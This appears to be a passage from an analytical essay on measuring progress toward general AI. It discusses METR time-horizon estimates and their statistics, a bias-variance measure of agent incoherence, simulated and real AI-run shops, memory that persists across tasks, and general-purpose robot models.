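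吴 reads the same figures less favourably, arguing that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. Every test in the table also takes place on a computer. Goertzel told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark, which no score in the table measures directly.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to measure breadth more systematically. It adapts the tests psychologists use to isolate people's mental abilities, and combines the results into an "AGI score" from 0 to 100 per cent, measured against a well-educated adult. Testing abilities separately makes it harder for a system's strengths to mask its weaknesses, as they can on a general task. Combining the results into a single score brings back some of that problem, because a system with no long-term memory could still score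 90 per cent if ten abilities counted equally.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known evidence on behavioural coherence, or keeping to one goal over many steps, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50 per cent horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

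The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points make *b* about 0.8. Extending the curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute, though METR warns that it can't accurately measure reliability that high.

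These figures can be used to test the argument that errors compound. If GPT-5 had run a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes. The actual figure was 25 minutes. On a task four times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, about nine hours, constant risk would leave a 6 per cent chance of success, but the fitted curve gives 24 per cent. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than constant risk would imply, and more reliable on long ones. Differences between tasks probably matter more than the number of steps. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

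Time horizons then grew quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 12 hours, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged collection would take a person eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

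On 20 November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

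ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis treated uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a much bigger advance than going from 3 minutes to 30. The similar difficulty of tasks between 2 and 30 minutes also makes an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes unreliable, because a small change in ability could move it a long way.

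A more basic problem is that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works on it. An agent may write in one attempt a program that a person would build in twenty stages, so a task that takes a person a week may not require the AI to pursue a goal for a week. METR partly addresses this by excluding tasks that split into independent pieces. Its long tasks do test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal, because they are typically more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

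### Judgement and real work

The November update also included tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR had only a few tasks without answer keys, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

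This partly supports Goertzel's remark about the missing spark, but a borderline mark after one year suggests the gap may not last.

Real work shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company used coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. If success is below half at two to four hours, the 50 per cent horizon on this work is probably around a tenth of a working week or less.

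Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' internal data with METR-style estimates at 80 per cent reliability. Faisal reports the real-world horizon as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's estimates for the same models, extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher.

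Some of this gap may arise because employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, and its 80 per cent horizon would look very short. The comparison also relies on extrapolated horizons that METR did not measure directly. Even so, a factor of 30 is large, and METR says that agents do worse on messy tasks and when a person judges the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR's horizons are best read as estimates of what an agent can do when someone has already specified the job clearly.

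An agent's work can also include specifying the task. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers asked for a job-hunting website. The previous model worked for over 13 minutes without asking a question and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user wanted to move into. The example is OpenAI's own, but long tasks need this behaviour, because an agent that starts from the wrong goal can waste the whole run even if it pursues that goal perfectly.

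### Consistent and inconsistent error

A success rate doesn't show how an agent fails. It might pursue the wrong goal every time, or do something different on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, separates these cases with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from attempt to attempt. A heater with a target of 20 degrees might end three nights at 17, 19 and 21. The average is 19, so the bias is −1 and the squared bias is 1. The variance is 2.67, which makes the total error 3.67. Incoherence is the share of that error due to variance, here 2.67 / 3.67, or 73 per cent. A heater that ended every night at 18 would have a slightly larger error, 4, but an incoherence of zero.

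Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, though not in all. They concluded that scale alone was unlikely to remove this incoherence, and that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This result weakens the hope that a large model will become a coherent controller simply by growing. But incoherence measures the share of error that is random, so it can rise even as behaviour becomes steadier. If a better model reduces total error from 10 to 2 and random error from 3 to 1, its incoherence rises from 30 to 50 per cent, although its behaviour is much steadier. Low incoherence doesn't prove purpose either, since a heater stuck at 18 degrees has zero incoherence.

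METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough comparison. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and we assume GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, its average error is 0.5. Variance accounts for 0.083 of that, so the incoherence is only 17 per cent. By this measure, the agent failed mostly because certain tasks were beyond it. But pass-or-fail scores hide part of the variance. An agent that fails the same task six times in six different ways counts as perfectly consistent, and the differences would appear only in the records of what it did.

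### Businesses run by AI

Running a shop is a good test of behavioural coherence because each step is easy, but it is hard to keep the steps consistent with one another for months. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. In the original trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a human player, but its worst run finished below $500. Some agents misread a delivery date, concluded that the business was failing, and never resumed sales.

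Those models are long out of date, and the simulation leaves out most of what makes a business hard to run. More recently, an AI ran a real shop in San Francisco by itself. Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, or about $500 a day. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

Both mistakes fit Chin and colleagues' description of incoherence, in which short-term goals work against long-term ones. Granting one request for leave is considerate and does little harm. But an agent that judges each request separately can keep granting them until nobody is left to open the shop, unless something in the loop keeps checking its decisions against the goal of staying in business.

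In the agent's defence, many new shops lose money at first, and nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager for comparison. The agent also kept a business with employees going for four months, which no AI could have attempted a few years earlier. We can't judge from one shop how well AI manages shops in general, but this case does show that skill at the separate tasks measured by benchmarks doesn't guarantee good management of the whole business.

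### What lasts after the task

Astra clearly learns within a game of ARC-AGI-3. It starts without knowing the rules, works them out from a few dozen observations, and learns new ones as later levels introduce them. This partly answers Bach's objection that language models need far too much text, because Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, although it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

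As with other language-model agents, almost all of this learning stays in the context rather than reaching the weights. Huxiu notes that even the notation Astra invents for a game is discarded afterwards, so it can't accumulate across tasks.

Developers are working on better storage. Arbisoft's *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?* describes an experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search earlier messages and results. A search can recover details that a summary left out.

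How much an agent gains from saving notes depends on whether saved text can substitute for changed weights. A person who has played fifty puzzle games remembers them and is also quicker to see what a new game is about. One way to test an agent for this would be to let it play a series of related games, then compare it on a new one with a fresh copy of the same model. If the fresh copy needed 100 actions and the experienced one 60, experience would have reduced the number of actions by 40 per cent. If both needed 100, the agent would have kept its notes but learned nothing general from them. A high score on each game separately can't distinguish these outcomes.

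The founders wanted a system that keeps extending what it can do, and this is where today's agents fall furthest short of their idea, at least between training runs. The developers, the harness and the model together do keep learning, since each new model trains partly on the work of earlier ones, but a company has to run that process.

### Control of a body

None of Astra's published scores involves a robot. The AGI Society lists several older measures for physical domains, including a collection of data from many types of robot and Waymo's comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars are among the best evidence that a machine can control something safely in a crowded and unpredictable place, but they are narrow AI, built for driving.

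With general robot models, researchers are trying to do for movement what language models did for text, by training one network on many robots and tasks. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The model first chooses the next small task in words, such as picking up a plate, and then generates a short burst of movement to carry it out. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, uses one model to plan and another to control movement. Both designs resemble the upper and lower levels of Albus's hierarchy, although what each level does was learned in training.

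Robots that can work in an unfamiliar home have a generality that earlier industrial robots lacked, which had to be programmed for each position of each part. But tidying for 15 minutes is a much shorter and simpler job than the week-long software tasks that METR describes, and a broken glass, unlike a damaged file, cannot be restored from a saved copy.

The other difference is time pressure. Astra had no time limit between moves in a puzzle game, and a software project allows similar pauses, but when the household robot has to deal with a cat in the washing machine, a correct plan is useless if it comes a minute late.
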